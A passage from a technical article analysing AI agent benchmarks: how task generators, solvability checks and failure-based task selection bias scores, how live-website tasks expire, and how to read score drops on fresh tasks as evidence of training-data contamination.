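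Eight models averaged 4.07 out of 10 on 18 first-round tasks and 3.59 on 18 second-round tasks by the same three generators. All eight scored lower in the second round, but their results are not independent evidence of a decline. Every model faced the same 36 tasks, so a few unusually hard puzzles in the second round could have lowered all the scores.

When a generator adds a requirement to a task, the verifier needs a new check. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes CUA-SEE, a system that therefore changes the task and verifier together. Its tasks take place in desktop programs such as spreadsheets. One agent writes the verifier, and another completes the task without seeing the verifier. Each agent then reviews the other's work.

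The average score fell from 60.6 to 47.5 between the first and fourth rounds of new tasks. The verifiers agreed with human judgements 84.0% of the time, so grading errors could explain some of the fall if they became more common as the tasks grew. CUA-SEE also accepts tasks for which it can check only some of the requirements, as long as it records the gaps, so an agent can get full marks for incomplete work.

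### The generator's habits

A model that writes many tasks tends to repeat itself. When Keren and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna for 100 airline tool sequences, only 56 were distinct. TASTE produced 68 distinct sequences of the same lengths. Its sampling method widens the range of tools but not of stories, because Gemini models write all the requests. These models also generate each customer's difficult behavior, guided by a list of tactics the researchers compiled.

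A generator can also change the mix of skills a benchmark tests. Web browsing made up 43.9% of GAIA but 27.1% of TRACE's new tasks, while reading different kinds of files rose from 16.0% to 28.2%. An agent that is good at browsing but poor at reading files would score lower on the new tasks even if the tasks within each category were no harder. BenchEvolver's expert reviewers counted 30 kinds of algorithm in the variants and 19 in the seeds. This broadens coverage but also favours models that know rare techniques.

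Models may even be able to practise for the style of generated tasks. *BenchEvolver* reports an experiment in which gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, trained either on original LiveCodeBench problems or on variants it had written itself. Training on the variants gave higher scores than training on the originals, by 2.5 points on hard human-written problems and by 4.6 points on variants written by Gemini 3 Flash. The tasks written by the two models may therefore share features that a model can learn through practice. But each condition had only two training runs, so the difference between these advantages could be due to chance.

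The obvious remedy is to use several generators. EvoProbe used eight in its first round and excluded each generator's score on its own tasks when comparing the difficulty of their tasks. For the second round, it kept only the three generators whose tasks were hardest. All three were OpenAI models, so the second round lost most of the variety among generators.

### What a solvability check removes

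If a checking agent has to solve every task unaided, the benchmark can contain only tasks within that agent's ability, and later agents will reach the maximum score early. The risk remains even when the checker gets help. TASTE's verifier rejected a quarter of the valid airline tasks in the test described above, and the tasks it rejects are probably harder than average.

BenchEvolver faces the same problem on SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks for which brute force rarely works. For these tasks, a model has to write a solution from the statement and pass at least half of the tests in one of three attempts. This check can't distinguish a clear task that is too hard for the model from one with a missing requirement, so the system may discard both.

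Most of these systems reduce the problem by giving the checker an advantage over the agents under test. TRACE's validator has the recorded steps, and TASTE's verifier has hints. BenchEvolver's brute-force program needs to finish only the smaller tests, so its time limits are easier to meet in practice. EvoProbe runs a solution script and asks people to review the task. ProEvolve generates a reference path through the environment, and CUA-SEE has an agent produce the finished state.

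However, a checker with such an advantage may not notice that the instructions are incomplete. For example, hints can supply a detail that the customer never mentions. Attempting the task from the instructions alone would reveal the gap, but a model could then again check only tasks it can solve. Human experts can make that attempt for tasks beyond current models, as Dan and colleagues' engineers did for SWE-Bench Pro V2, but this removes much of the cost saving.

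### Selecting tasks that a model failed

As with the Hard split of SWE-Bench Pro V2, choosing tasks because a model failed them puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose model A faces 100 tasks. It passes 50 of them 90% of the time and the other 50 only 10% of the time, so its expected score is 50%. A benchmark designer runs A once and keeps the tasks it fails. On average, these are 5 of A's easy tasks and 45 of its hard ones. If A attempts the 50 remaining tasks again, its expected score is

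(5 × 0.9 + 45 × 0.1) / 50 = 18%

Model B is equally capable and also finds half of the original tasks easy and half hard. If its hard tasks are unrelated to A's, half of the remaining tasks are easy for B and it still scores 50%. If they are the same tasks, B falls to 18% as well. In general, let q be the share of A's hard tasks that are also hard for B. B's expected score on the remaining tasks is then

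0.82 − 0.64q

With q = 0.75, B scores 34% and appears to be 16 points better than A, although the two were equal on the full set. If A is last year's model and B is this year's, the chart falsely shows progress.

The systems differ in whose failures affect the choice of tasks:

| System | Models whose failures affect the choice | Does the benchmark also score them? |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE, on GAIA | Qwen3-235B | No |
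| BenchEvolver | Two models, one from OpenAI and one from Google | Yes |
| TASTE, on τ²-Bench | None for individual tasks | |
| ProEvolve | None | |
| EvoProbe | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, as a filter; in the second round also eight other models, whose earlier failures guide the new tasks | The filter model no, though it scores a later version; the other eight yes |
| CUA-SEE | A group of agents | Yes |

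BenchEvolver excluded Claude models from its selection panel because they scored slightly lower and including them might have produced tasks that targeted weaknesses particular to Claude. By the same reasoning, its tasks may target weaknesses particular to the GPT and Gemini models on the panel. For the hard problems, the system chose seeds that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually solved and variants that they often failed. Both choices seem to exaggerate the drop in these models' scores from seeds to variants.

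The scores offer some support for this. Qwen 3.7 Max, which was not on the panel, had the lowest score of eight models on the hard seeds (74.4%) but the second highest on the variants (58.6%), ahead of both panel members. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was also not on the panel, fell from 83.7% to 23.2%. The variants are clearly harder for models outside the panel too, and the selection effect explains only part of the drop.

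Keren and colleagues provide a second hint that making tasks harder for particular models lowers those models' scores more than other models' scores. They targeted Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when making tasks harder in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate everyday apps. These two models lost 34 and 30 points, while two DeepSeek models lost 24 and 30. With 50 tasks and one run per model, the difference is too small to be conclusive.

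TASTE largely avoids the problem on τ²-Bench because it keeps tasks that agents solve. Keren and colleagues chose Gemini over GPT-5.2 to make the tasks harder because agents failed Gemini's versions more often, but they made this choice for the whole set. CUA-SEE uses several agents' results to decide which tasks to vary, and estimates the difficulty of new tasks from their requirements. It puts tasks aimed at one agent's weaknesses in a separate diagnostic set. However, a weakness that all these agents share can still shape the main benchmark and give an advantage to an agent outside the group.

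Designers need to run A again after the selection because A scored 0% on the remaining tasks in the run that selected them. The second run corrects for bad luck and raises A's score to 18%, but it doesn't make the comparison with B fair. For a fair comparison, designers can select tasks with models that they won't compare, as TRACE did on GAIA, although closely related models may still be at a disadvantage. They can also publish scores on a random sample of valid tasks taken before the difficulty filter, where A and B would both score 50%.

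## Tasks that depend on live websites and recent events

The task list of a web benchmark can stay fixed while the websites it uses change. An agent looking for a hotel on Booking.com today meets different pages, prices and pop-ups from an agent that followed the same instruction a year ago. Tasks in containers also drift, but the problem is much worse for web tasks because almost nothing they depend on is stored with them. The same list of tasks therefore becomes a different test over time, and nobody can run a new agent on last year's websites to measure the difference.

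### How web tasks expire

Mind2Web (2023) contains 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, with a recording of the clicks a person made to complete each task. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 of these tasks in *An Illusion of Progress?* and found that 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated recording. Some of those tasks could still be completed, since a website redesign can make the recorded clicks useless without making the task impossible. *WebForge* (2026) cites a lower figure from the WebCanvas project, which found that 12% of sampled Mind2Web tasks expired within a year.

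Sometimes the site works but the stored answer is wrong. *WebFovea* (2026) describes a web agent's results on 100 public tasks from a live-site benchmark. In 13 of them, the reference answer no longer matched the website or used a different definition, such as a gas's warming effect over 100 years instead of 20. Another 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network. Some tasks may have had both problems, so together they could lower an agent's score by up to 29 points for reasons unrelated to its ability. Two laboratories could also test the same agent on the same day and get different scores because a site blocks only one of them.

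### WebVoyager

WebVoyager, released in 2024, has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon and Google Flights. Its creators have not actively maintained it, so each evaluator has had to decide how to handle expired tasks. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited the tasks and compared how developers had used them.

More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, such as a search for a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024. Evaluators moved these dates into the future, often without explaining how. The choice of new dates affects difficulty, because on some sites an agent has to click through a calendar month by month.

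Evaluators also removed different tasks and graded the rest differently:

| Agent | Tasks scored | Grading | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 643 | By hand | 73.2% |
| Convergence | 640 | Automatic, then a full check by hand | 82% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Automatic | 85.8% |
| Browser Use | 588 | Automatic, with failures rechecked by hand | 89% |
| Project Mariner (Google) | Unknown | By hand, three people per task | 83.5% |
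| Operator (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | 87% |

Browser Use's developers dropped 55 tasks as "impossible", but Akkil and colleagues judged many of them merely difficult. The agent's 89% score corresponds to about 523 passes. On the full set, it would have scored about 81% if it had failed all 55 dropped tasks, which is below Skyvern and Convergence, and about 90% if it had passed them all. The developers also rechecked only the runs their automatic grader had not passed, so they could correct errors that lowered the score but not errors that raised it.

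Skyvern's developers also rewrote tasks. One task asked for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating, and they lowered the requirement to 4.5 stars. Perfect ratings are much rarer, so the original task can require searching several pages of results.

WebVoyager evaluations also differ in how they handle blocked access. The Agent-E paper counted a task as failed if the site showed a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors), while most others did not report how they handled such cases. Its tests also ran from India, where a site such as ESPN may show a different homepage. With so many differences, a gap of a few points between two WebVoyager scores is weak evidence that one agent is better.

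Studies still used different task sets in 2026. In *RMSWeb*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored their agents on 588 tasks and compared them with published results, some of which covered 595 tasks and others only 12 of the sites. They based their set on Browser Use's and described the 55 missing tasks as outdated or unverifiable, which conflicts with the audit's finding that many were just difficult. They ran all their own models within the same period so that changes to the sites would affect each model about equally.

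### What Emergence WebVoyager changes

Akkil and colleagues' revised benchmark has 535 tasks. Each names the website to use, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails. A script fills in the dates just before the test, so the Bali hotel task always asks for a stay starting 20 days later. This keeps the number of calendar clicks roughly constant, although hotel prices and availability still vary by season. The revision also replaced a request for locksmiths "open now" with one for locksmiths open at 10 a.m.

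Under the rules, a person may also solve a CAPTCHA for the agent, and evaluators may repeat a run that failed because of an outage or a block, but not one that failed because of the agent's own mistake. Two people grade each run against written criteria. They agreed 95.9% of the time, whereas automatic graders on the original WebVoyager agreed with people on 60–80% of tasks.

Operator scored 68.6% on this version, below the 87% OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. Its results ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. OpenAI's figure could still be correct, because Akkil and colleagues had replaced easy tasks with harder ones and required the agent to stay on the named site, and the websites or Operator itself may have changed between the two tests. Grading the same runs under both sets of rules would have shown how much of the drop came from the grading.

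### Replacing dead tasks

Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites. They promised that if a task stops working, they will replace it with one of similar difficulty. A task is easy if a person needs up to 5 steps to complete it, medium if 6 to 10, and hard if 11 or more.

These bands do reflect difficulty to some extent. A simple agent that could only run a Google search and open a result solved nearly 50% of the easy tasks it tried, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. But the bands are wide, and a 12-step task could replace a 40-step one because both count as hard. Xue and colleagues point out that the same goal can be much harder on one site than on another because of how the site is built.

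Replacing tasks changes an agent's score by the share of tasks replaced multiplied by the difference in pass rate between the new tasks and the ones they replace. If maintainers replace 60 of the 300 tasks and agents pass the new ones 15 percentage points more often, scores rise by an average of 3 points with no change in the agents.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) describes a benchmark of 130 longer research tasks and likewise states that replacements will have "similar complexity and scope", but gives no test for either. The researchers timed people on 30 of the tasks and could use the same measurements to check replacements. On average, people spent 18 minutes and visited 110 webpages per task.

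Mind2Web 2 should need fewer replacements because agents can use any source. Each task has its own grading program, which checks whether the answer meets the requirements and whether the cited pages support it. In 57 tasks, such as those asking for current product prices, the correct answer can change over time. Mind2Web 2 excludes tasks whose answers change constantly, such as exchange rates, which makes it more stable but somewhat less realistic.

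*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) adopts the Mind2Web 2 rule for another web benchmark and adds regular manual checks, a change log and an archive of every earlier version. Readers can use the archive to see what an old score measured, but they can't repeat the old test, because the archive holds only the tasks and grading programs, not the websites as they were.

An easier way to find tasks that no longer work is to replay successful runs, as in *PersonaTrail* (2026). A program repeats the recorded actions on the live site, and the task stays if at least three replays reach the right page. Otherwise, a strong model gets the instruction and the correct target and tries to reach it. These checks can show that a task is still possible, but not that it is as hard as before.

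Akkil and colleagues suggest removing a dead task and recalculating every earlier score without it. This avoids having to judge similarity, but it requires evaluators to have published results for each task. It also shrinks the benchmark, and the remaining tasks are likely to be on sites that rarely change.

### The same agents and the same answers a month later

*Everyday Bench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of time directly. Its 77 tasks include finding a bag under $75 that is suitable for a full day's backpacking. The criteria are fixed, but an agent may recommend any bag that meets them. On the day of grading, a model opens the pages the agent cited and checks whether they support the agent's claims.

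In the first experiment, Huang and colleagues reran three agents 30 days later and graded each run promptly. The order of the agents' average scores did not change. On individual tasks, 299 of 342 pairwise orderings (87.4%) stayed the same. Three agents on 77 tasks give only 231 pairs at any one time, so the 342 must include other comparisons.

The web may not have caused the other 43 orderings to change, because two runs on the same day might have disagreed about as often. The experiment didn't include a same-day repeat for comparison. Still, it suggests that agents with clearly different averages keep their order for at least a month.

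The second experiment graded the same answers again later. Their average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. The answers were the same, so the drop came from changes on the web: prices were different, offers had ended, or pages that supported a claim had perhaps become inaccessible. Scores from new runs did not decline steadily.

This means evaluators cannot regrade old solutions as they can for software tasks. If an evaluator graded last month's answers alongside a new agent's fresh ones, the new agent could appear more than 7 points better without being more capable. Saving the cited pages at the time of the run would prevent this. *WebFovea* similarly suggests that benchmark authors store reference answers with a dated screenshot.

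### Questions about recent, obscure facts

Search benchmarks usually ask about settled facts so that the answers don't change, but an agent may already know those facts. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests this on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions meant to require long searches. Without any tools, the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Such a model may use the web mainly to confirm a guess.

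A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers gave six models a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer. The models' average score was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without a search tool. They apparently abandoned correct guesses when their searches found no support.

LiveBrowseComp has 335 questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from six regularly updated sources, covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. The benchmark excludes famous events, because models might learn about them late in training, and questions whose answers are likely to change. It also excludes any question that one of three human testers solved within 30 minutes. This filter relies on human results, so it doesn't penalise a particular model the way selecting questions that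 model failed would.

Closed-book accuracy was below 2% for every model tested. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's summary gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but its detailed results show drops of 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0.

The ranking also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 rising from last place to sixth and GLM 5.1 falling from fourth to seventh. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.74, lower than the 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only 11 models, though, DeepSeek v3.2's rise accounts for much of the disagreement.

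*LiveBrowseComp* also compares how hard its questions and BrowseComp's are for people, a check that the replacement rules lack. People who had not written the questions tried both benchmarks and had to search for at least two hours before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that the two sets are about equally hard for people. The new questions could still be harder for agents, for example if an agent's search tool covers recent pages poorly.

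The protection is temporary, because later models will have trained on material from those 90 days and the questions and answers are public. Keeping closed-book scores low requires new questions, and each batch needs its own human comparison to show that the difficulty hasn't changed.

### Rebuilt websites

Evaluators can make web tasks repeatable by hosting the sites themselves. The simplest way is to use saved pages, as the original Mind2Web did, but then an agent can follow only the recorded path. A working copy of a site lets the agent explore. WebArena, for example, has 812 tasks on four self-hosted web applications. But these copies take a lot of effort to build, so such benchmarks cover few sites and leave out much of what makes real sites difficult.

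*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses copies of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop to study how changes in web design affect agents. Each site has six interfaces modelled on different periods of web design. The 231 goals and the underlying data are the same in every version, so any difference in scores between versions must come from the interface or from random variation between runs.

The small model Qwen-3 VL 8B solved 2.6% of the tasks on the oldest design and 21.4% on the fourth when it worked from screenshots with numbered labels on the buttons and links. When it read the page's code instead, its scores varied only between 20.4% and 27.8%. People solved 97.1% of the tasks on every design.

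A redesign can therefore make a task much harder for an agent while people do just as well as before. This is a reason to doubt any replacement rule that measures difficulty only by human effort. Ishmam and Marino tested only small open models, and stronger agents may handle unfamiliar designs better.

Training on one interface design made models less adaptable. After training on the oldest interface, a small text-based model scored 23.0% on that interface, but its score on the fifth, which imitates today's websites, fell from 18.8% to 9.7%. A benchmark whose copied sites never change would not reveal this drop.

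*OS-Omni* (2026) describes a compromise between copied sites and a refreshed pool. Of its first 300 tasks, 180 use imitation banking, shopping and travel applications, and its designers plan to release further sets of 300. Each set stays fixed and every score is reported with the set's version number, but each new set is meant to be harder than the last.

### Answers stored as code

Some questions have answers that change but are easy to calculate, such as how many customers a company gained last week. In *Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks*, Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues (2026) store a short program in place of the answer. When the agent runs, the program queries the same database and calculates the reference answer. A model then breaks the agent's answer and the reference answer into individual claims and compares them.

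A test of the method on 53 cases compared the grading model's verdicts with those of three experts, using a correlation measure on which 1 means full agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The correlation was 0.427 for grading with stored code, 0.331 for grading with written instructions for finding the answer, and −0.379 for grading with no reference. Even the best result shows only moderate agreement, and the sample is small.

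The experiment also didn't test the method's main advantage, which is that the reference stays correct as real data change. The database was synthetic, and the program in the published example looks up a stored description instead of calculating anything from current data. The results do show that a reference in code helped the grader.

The method needs direct access to the data and an expert to write each program. It suits a company's own database better than the open web, where a program that reads a public page may break when the page is redesigned. The method also updates only the answer, so a question's difficulty can change over time. The same question may be harder this week if last week's data have gaps or unusual entries.

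### Forecasting questions

A benchmark can also use questions about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, launched in 2024, and FutureX, launched in 2025, regularly collect new questions, record the agents' predictions and score them once the outcomes are known. An agent can't have memorised the answers or look them up online during the test. It can still copy someone else's forecast, such as the current odds on a prediction market.

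Questions about future events delay the results. A question about next year's inflation can't be scored until next year, by which time the model may be out of date. Questions that resolve within a week give faster results, but they test short-term prediction, which may require different skills than long-term prediction. Asking about past events would remove the wait but bring back the risk that the agent already knows the answer or looks it up.

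Scores also depend heavily on which questions happen to be in a round. For yes-or-no questions, a common measure is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability p of every event can't expect a score of zero, because the outcomes are still uncertain. The expected score on each question is

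p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This ideal forecaster averages 0.25 if every event in a round has a 50% chance, and 0.09 if every event has a 90% chance. The forecaster is equally good in both rounds, but the first score looks almost three times as bad. Chance adds further variation, especially when one surprise, such as a market crash, decides many questions.

To compare old and new models on the same forecasting questions, the old models have to enter each new round before its events take place, which is possible only if their developers still offer them. New models cannot take an old round under the original conditions because the outcomes are now public.

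## What a lower score on fresh tasks shows

A model usually scores lower on fresh tasks than on old ones. People often attribute the whole difference to contamination, inferring that the old tasks were in the training data and that leaked answers inflated the old score.

A score can also fall when the model has memorised nothing. The new tasks may be harder, more often faulty, or drawn from projects less well covered in its training data. The harness may also suit the old tasks better, because teams often develop and tune their harnesses on parts of SWE-bench, as Badertdinov and colleagues point out.

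### The gap on SWE-bench-Live

When Zhang and colleagues launched SWE-bench-Live, the best agent they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness, solved 19.25% of the 1,319 new tasks. The best entries on SWE-bench Verified were scoring above 60% at the time, but many had used far more attempts or steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the same agent on Verified with the same settings, and it scored 43.20%. They consider the 24-point gap a possible sign of overfitting to SWE-bench.

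The two sets differ in more than age, because people had screened the tasks in Verified but not the new ones. Screening can matter a lot. GPT-4o's score on Verified was a little over twice its score on the original SWE-bench. If Claude's score had changed in the same proportion, it would have solved about 21% of the unscreened old tasks, close to its result on the new ones. The proportion may well differ for another model and harness, but screening could plausibly explain most of the gap. The new tasks also need larger fixes, averaging 103 lines across 3.3 files, about three times the lines and twice the files of those in SWE-bench.

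Zhang and colleagues also compared tasks within the new pool, none of which humans had screened. The agent solved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89% of the other 1,103. The SWE-bench projects are larger, averaging 223,000 lines of code compared with 68,000 for the others. Agents generally do worse on larger projects, so Zhang and colleagues see the higher score on the SWE-bench projects as further support for overfitting.

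The difference is 4.1 points, and its standard error is

√[ 0.2296 × 0.7704 / 216 + 0.1889 × 0.8111 / 1,103 ] ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 points. The 95% interval runs from about −2 to +10 points, so the data are compatible with no advantage on familiar projects and also with a substantial one. The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats every task as independent and 210 of the 216 tasks come from just four projects: Matplotlib, Pylint, Sphinx and xarray. One unusually easy project among them could produce the whole difference.

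Even on new tasks from the projects used in Verified, the agent scored 20 points lower than on Verified itself, so the change of projects probably explains little of the 24-point gap. The comparison is imperfect because Django supplies more of Verified than any other project but has no tasks in the new pool. The gap could still be due to harder tasks, faulty tasks or memorised answers. Running the agent on the original, unscreened SWE-bench would have removed the difference in screening.

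Many of the new tasks were older than the model, so their answers could have been in its training data. The pool starts with issues from January 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. If leaked answers had helped much within this pool, the agent should have done better on the earlier tasks, but its pass rate stayed roughly level from quarter to quarter. Leaked answers could still have raised scores on Verified, because its answers had been public for longer.

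Chen and colleagues disguised the projects in Verified, which gives a rough estimate of how much of such a gap familiarity can explain. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of Verified and 17.3% of 110 newer tasks from SWE-rebench, a gap of 29.5 points. Disguising the projects lowered its Verified score to 35.6%, which closes 11.2 points of the gap, or 38%. The other 18.3 points could come from the newer tasks being harder or more often faulty, or from memories that survive the disguise. These shares are approximate because there were only 110 newer tasks.

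### Comparing changes instead of levels

Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven open models on Verified and on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025, using the same simple harness for both. Every model scored lower on the fresh tasks.

| Model | Verified | Fresh tasks | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 35.2% | 21.9% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 54% |
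| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 65% |

These drops have the same possible explanations as the one on SWE-bench-Live. The two DeepSeek releases allow a better test. The newer release gained 4.5 points on Verified but lost 0.6 on the fresh tasks, so the two changes differ by

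(39.7 − 35.2) − (21.3 − 21.9) = 5.1 points

Anything that lowers both releases' scores on the fresh tasks by the same amount cancels out of this figure. If the fresh pool were 15 points harder for everyone, the newer release would still lead by 4.5 points there. The 5.1 points, if real, must come from something that helped the newer release on the old tasks in particular. Either memorised answers or extra training on SWE-bench's 12 projects would do that.

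The cancellation is only approximate, because an improvement usually adds fewer points on a harder test. The newer release scored about 13% higher than the older one on Verified. The same proportional gain on the fresh tasks would have been 2.8 points, which makes the shortfall 3.4 points instead of 5.1.

The published standard errors also make the result look firmer than it is, because they cover only the variation between repeat runs. Combining all four gives

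√(0.52² + 0.35² + 1.44² + 0.98²) ≈ 1.9 points

On that basis, 5.1 points would be a clear difference. But the choice of tasks adds uncertainty, and the published percentages imply there were only 105 fresh tasks.

Both releases faced the same tasks, so the error from the choice of tasks depends on how much the difference between their pass rates varies from task to task. If σ is the standard deviation of that difference, choosing n tasks adds a standard error of σ/√n. With a σ of 25 points, the added error is 2.4 points on the 105 fresh tasks and 1.1 points on the 500 tasks in Verified. Including the variation between runs, the total standard error is about 3.3 points, and the 95% interval for the 5.1 points runs from about −1 to +11. With a σ of 15 points, the total would be about 2.5 points, and the interval would just exclude zero. Results for each task would show which value of σ is more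 accurate.

On the January 2025 tasks, the newer release beat the older one by 21.7% to 19.1%, which is a reason to suspect chance. Using these tasks as the fresh set reduces the 5.1 points to 1.9. They are a less clean test, though, because they are older than the March release, and its training data may include some of the fixes.

Newer models also don't consistently lose a larger share of their score. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout both came out after 1 March 2025, yet Maverick kept 76% of its score and Scout 60%. Badertdinov and colleagues conclude only that contamination might have inflated some models' scores on Verified, and these data support little more than that.

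### Drops at the training cutoff

Researchers can also make the inference from a single benchmark by sorting its questions by date and looking for a drop in scores at the model's training cutoff. The questions come from the same source, which removes many of the differences between pools. Jain and colleagues found such drops on LiveCodeBench. However, *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) found that a drop can appear or disappear depending on how the questions are written, even when the source material is the same.

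One study used 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted online between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from these papers into questions that have one definite answer and need more than five steps of reasoning. An automatic filter left 1,690 questions, and people rejected 47 of those, leaving 1,643. Eight models from four developers answered them without web access. The models' stated knowledge cutoffs ranged from October 2023 to January 2025.

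Scores rose after the cutoff by an average of 2.2 points, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.8. The interval is too narrow, because it treats 16 combinations of model and subject as independent even though the models answered the same questions. Zhang, Dev and colleagues suggest that later papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the questions easier. If so, difficulty can change over time even when the source and the method stay the same. If the questions became harder instead, the lower scores would look like contamination.

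They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of such papers, in which a model had to restore five missing terms. This time scores did fall after the cutoff. On papers from an earlier benchmark, three models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points. On 400 of the newly collected papers, three other models lost only 0.7 to 2.3 points.

The test on LiveCodeBench is the most relevant to coding agents. Zhang, Dev and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 contest problems from May 2023 to March 2024, changing the names, story and test values but keeping the algorithm. For example, a problem about two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about two weights with a given total. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored lower on original problems from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones, but their scores on the rewritten problems showed no clear drop after the cutoffs.

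Rewriting did not always have this effect. On multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini's drop shrank from 7.6 to 5.0 points, while GPT-4's 1.0-point drop became a 2.8-point rise.

On one reading of these results, a drop at the cutoff doesn't prove contamination. A model knows less about events after its cutoff, so it would do worse on the later Wikipedia questions even if no test question had leaked. Likewise, the missing words in a recent abstract may be terms that were rare when the model was trained.

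But rewriting may also hide memorisation, because a model might recognise a problem by its wording and fail to see that the same algorithm solves the version with a new story. In that case, contamination did cause the original drop, and rewriting removed the model's advantage on the older problems.

An experiment with OLMo 2, whose training data is public, shows how well rewriting source material can hide a model's exposure to it. Zhang, Dev and colleagues chose 40 papers that the model had trained on and tested it with fill-in-the-blank questions and questions written by o4-mini about each paper. They then estimated how strongly each of 10,000 training documents had influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions and 17.5% of the o4-mini questions. Because the model had seen all 40 papers, Zhang, Dev and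 colleagues stress that the lack of a drop in scores on fresh tasks does not prove that a benchmark is uncontaminated.

For LiveCodeBench, memorization of the older problems seems the more likely explanation. The rewritten problems use the same algorithms as the originals, so if later contests had been harder, the drop should have remained after the rewriting. The main alternative is that rewriting changed the difficulty of older and newer problems by different amounts, perhaps by clarifying confusing statements. It would help to know which scores changed, because if models had memorized the older problems, rewriting would lower scores on those without affecting scores on the newer ones.

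Rewriting test items can change their difficulty. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) examined HellaSwag, in which models choose the most plausible ending to a passage. Clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased items, as large a drop as in models deliberately trained on the test. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtract a clean model's drop from every other model's. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points for two models on slightly altered versions of 89 coding tasks. Without a similar baseline, these drops are hard to interpret because the alterations may have made the tasks harder.

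### A check on the make-up of the question pool

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested whether a change in the questions could explain an apparent contamination effect. The study compared ten commercial models with five small ones on yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. On 208 questions, many of which had resolved before the commercial models' cutoffs, the small models' average forecast had a Brier score 35.8% worse than the commercial models'. The gap was 8.9% on 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff.

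Douven had collected 46 of those 94 questions separately, so they might have been of a different kind. On the other 48, which came from the original pool, the gap was 13.4%, so the added questions did not cause the gap to shrink. Douven concludes that contamination caused it to shrink, rather than question type or difficulty. This conclusion is too strong, because the 48 are also the latest questions in the pool and may differ from the earlier ones in other ways.

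The small models offer some further evidence, since they had trained on almost none of the outcomes. As in the DeepSeek comparison, they serve as a check on whether the later questions were harder. Their Brier score hardly changed between the full set (0.345) and the 94 later questions (0.340), while the commercial models' score worsened from 0.254 to 0.312. But the small models are a poor gauge of difficulty because they did worse on both sets than always answering 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Their scores would hardly change even if the later questions were harder.

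*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents by asking them to rediscover the findings of published machine-learning papers. It compared results by task difficulty and by the models' cutoffs, and found no strong evidence of systematic contamination. Its main set has only 30 tasks, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

### Uncertain training cutoffs

Any comparison of scores before and after a training cutoff depends on knowing the cutoff date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that developers publish cutoff dates to warn users that the model may be unreliable on later events. Developers don't promise that the training data contain nothing newer, and the real cutoff can be a few months later than the stated one.

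Some developers give two cutoff dates for a model. According to *FinCutBench* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude Haiku 4.5 has reliable knowledge up to February 2025 but training data up to July. A test of the model's financial knowledge put the boundary in February. The discrepancy was larger for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. *LLMLagBench* (2025) gives July 2024 as the company's declared cutoff but found that the model's reliable knowledge ended in September 2023. When asked, the model gave September 2021 as its cutoff.

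A wrong date usually makes contamination look smaller, because it puts some tasks in the wrong group. Suppose that exposure raises the pass rate by Δ points, that a share a of the tasks labelled "before" were not in the training data, and that a share b of those labelled "after" were. If the tasks are otherwise equally hard, the expected drop is

Δ × (1 − a − b)

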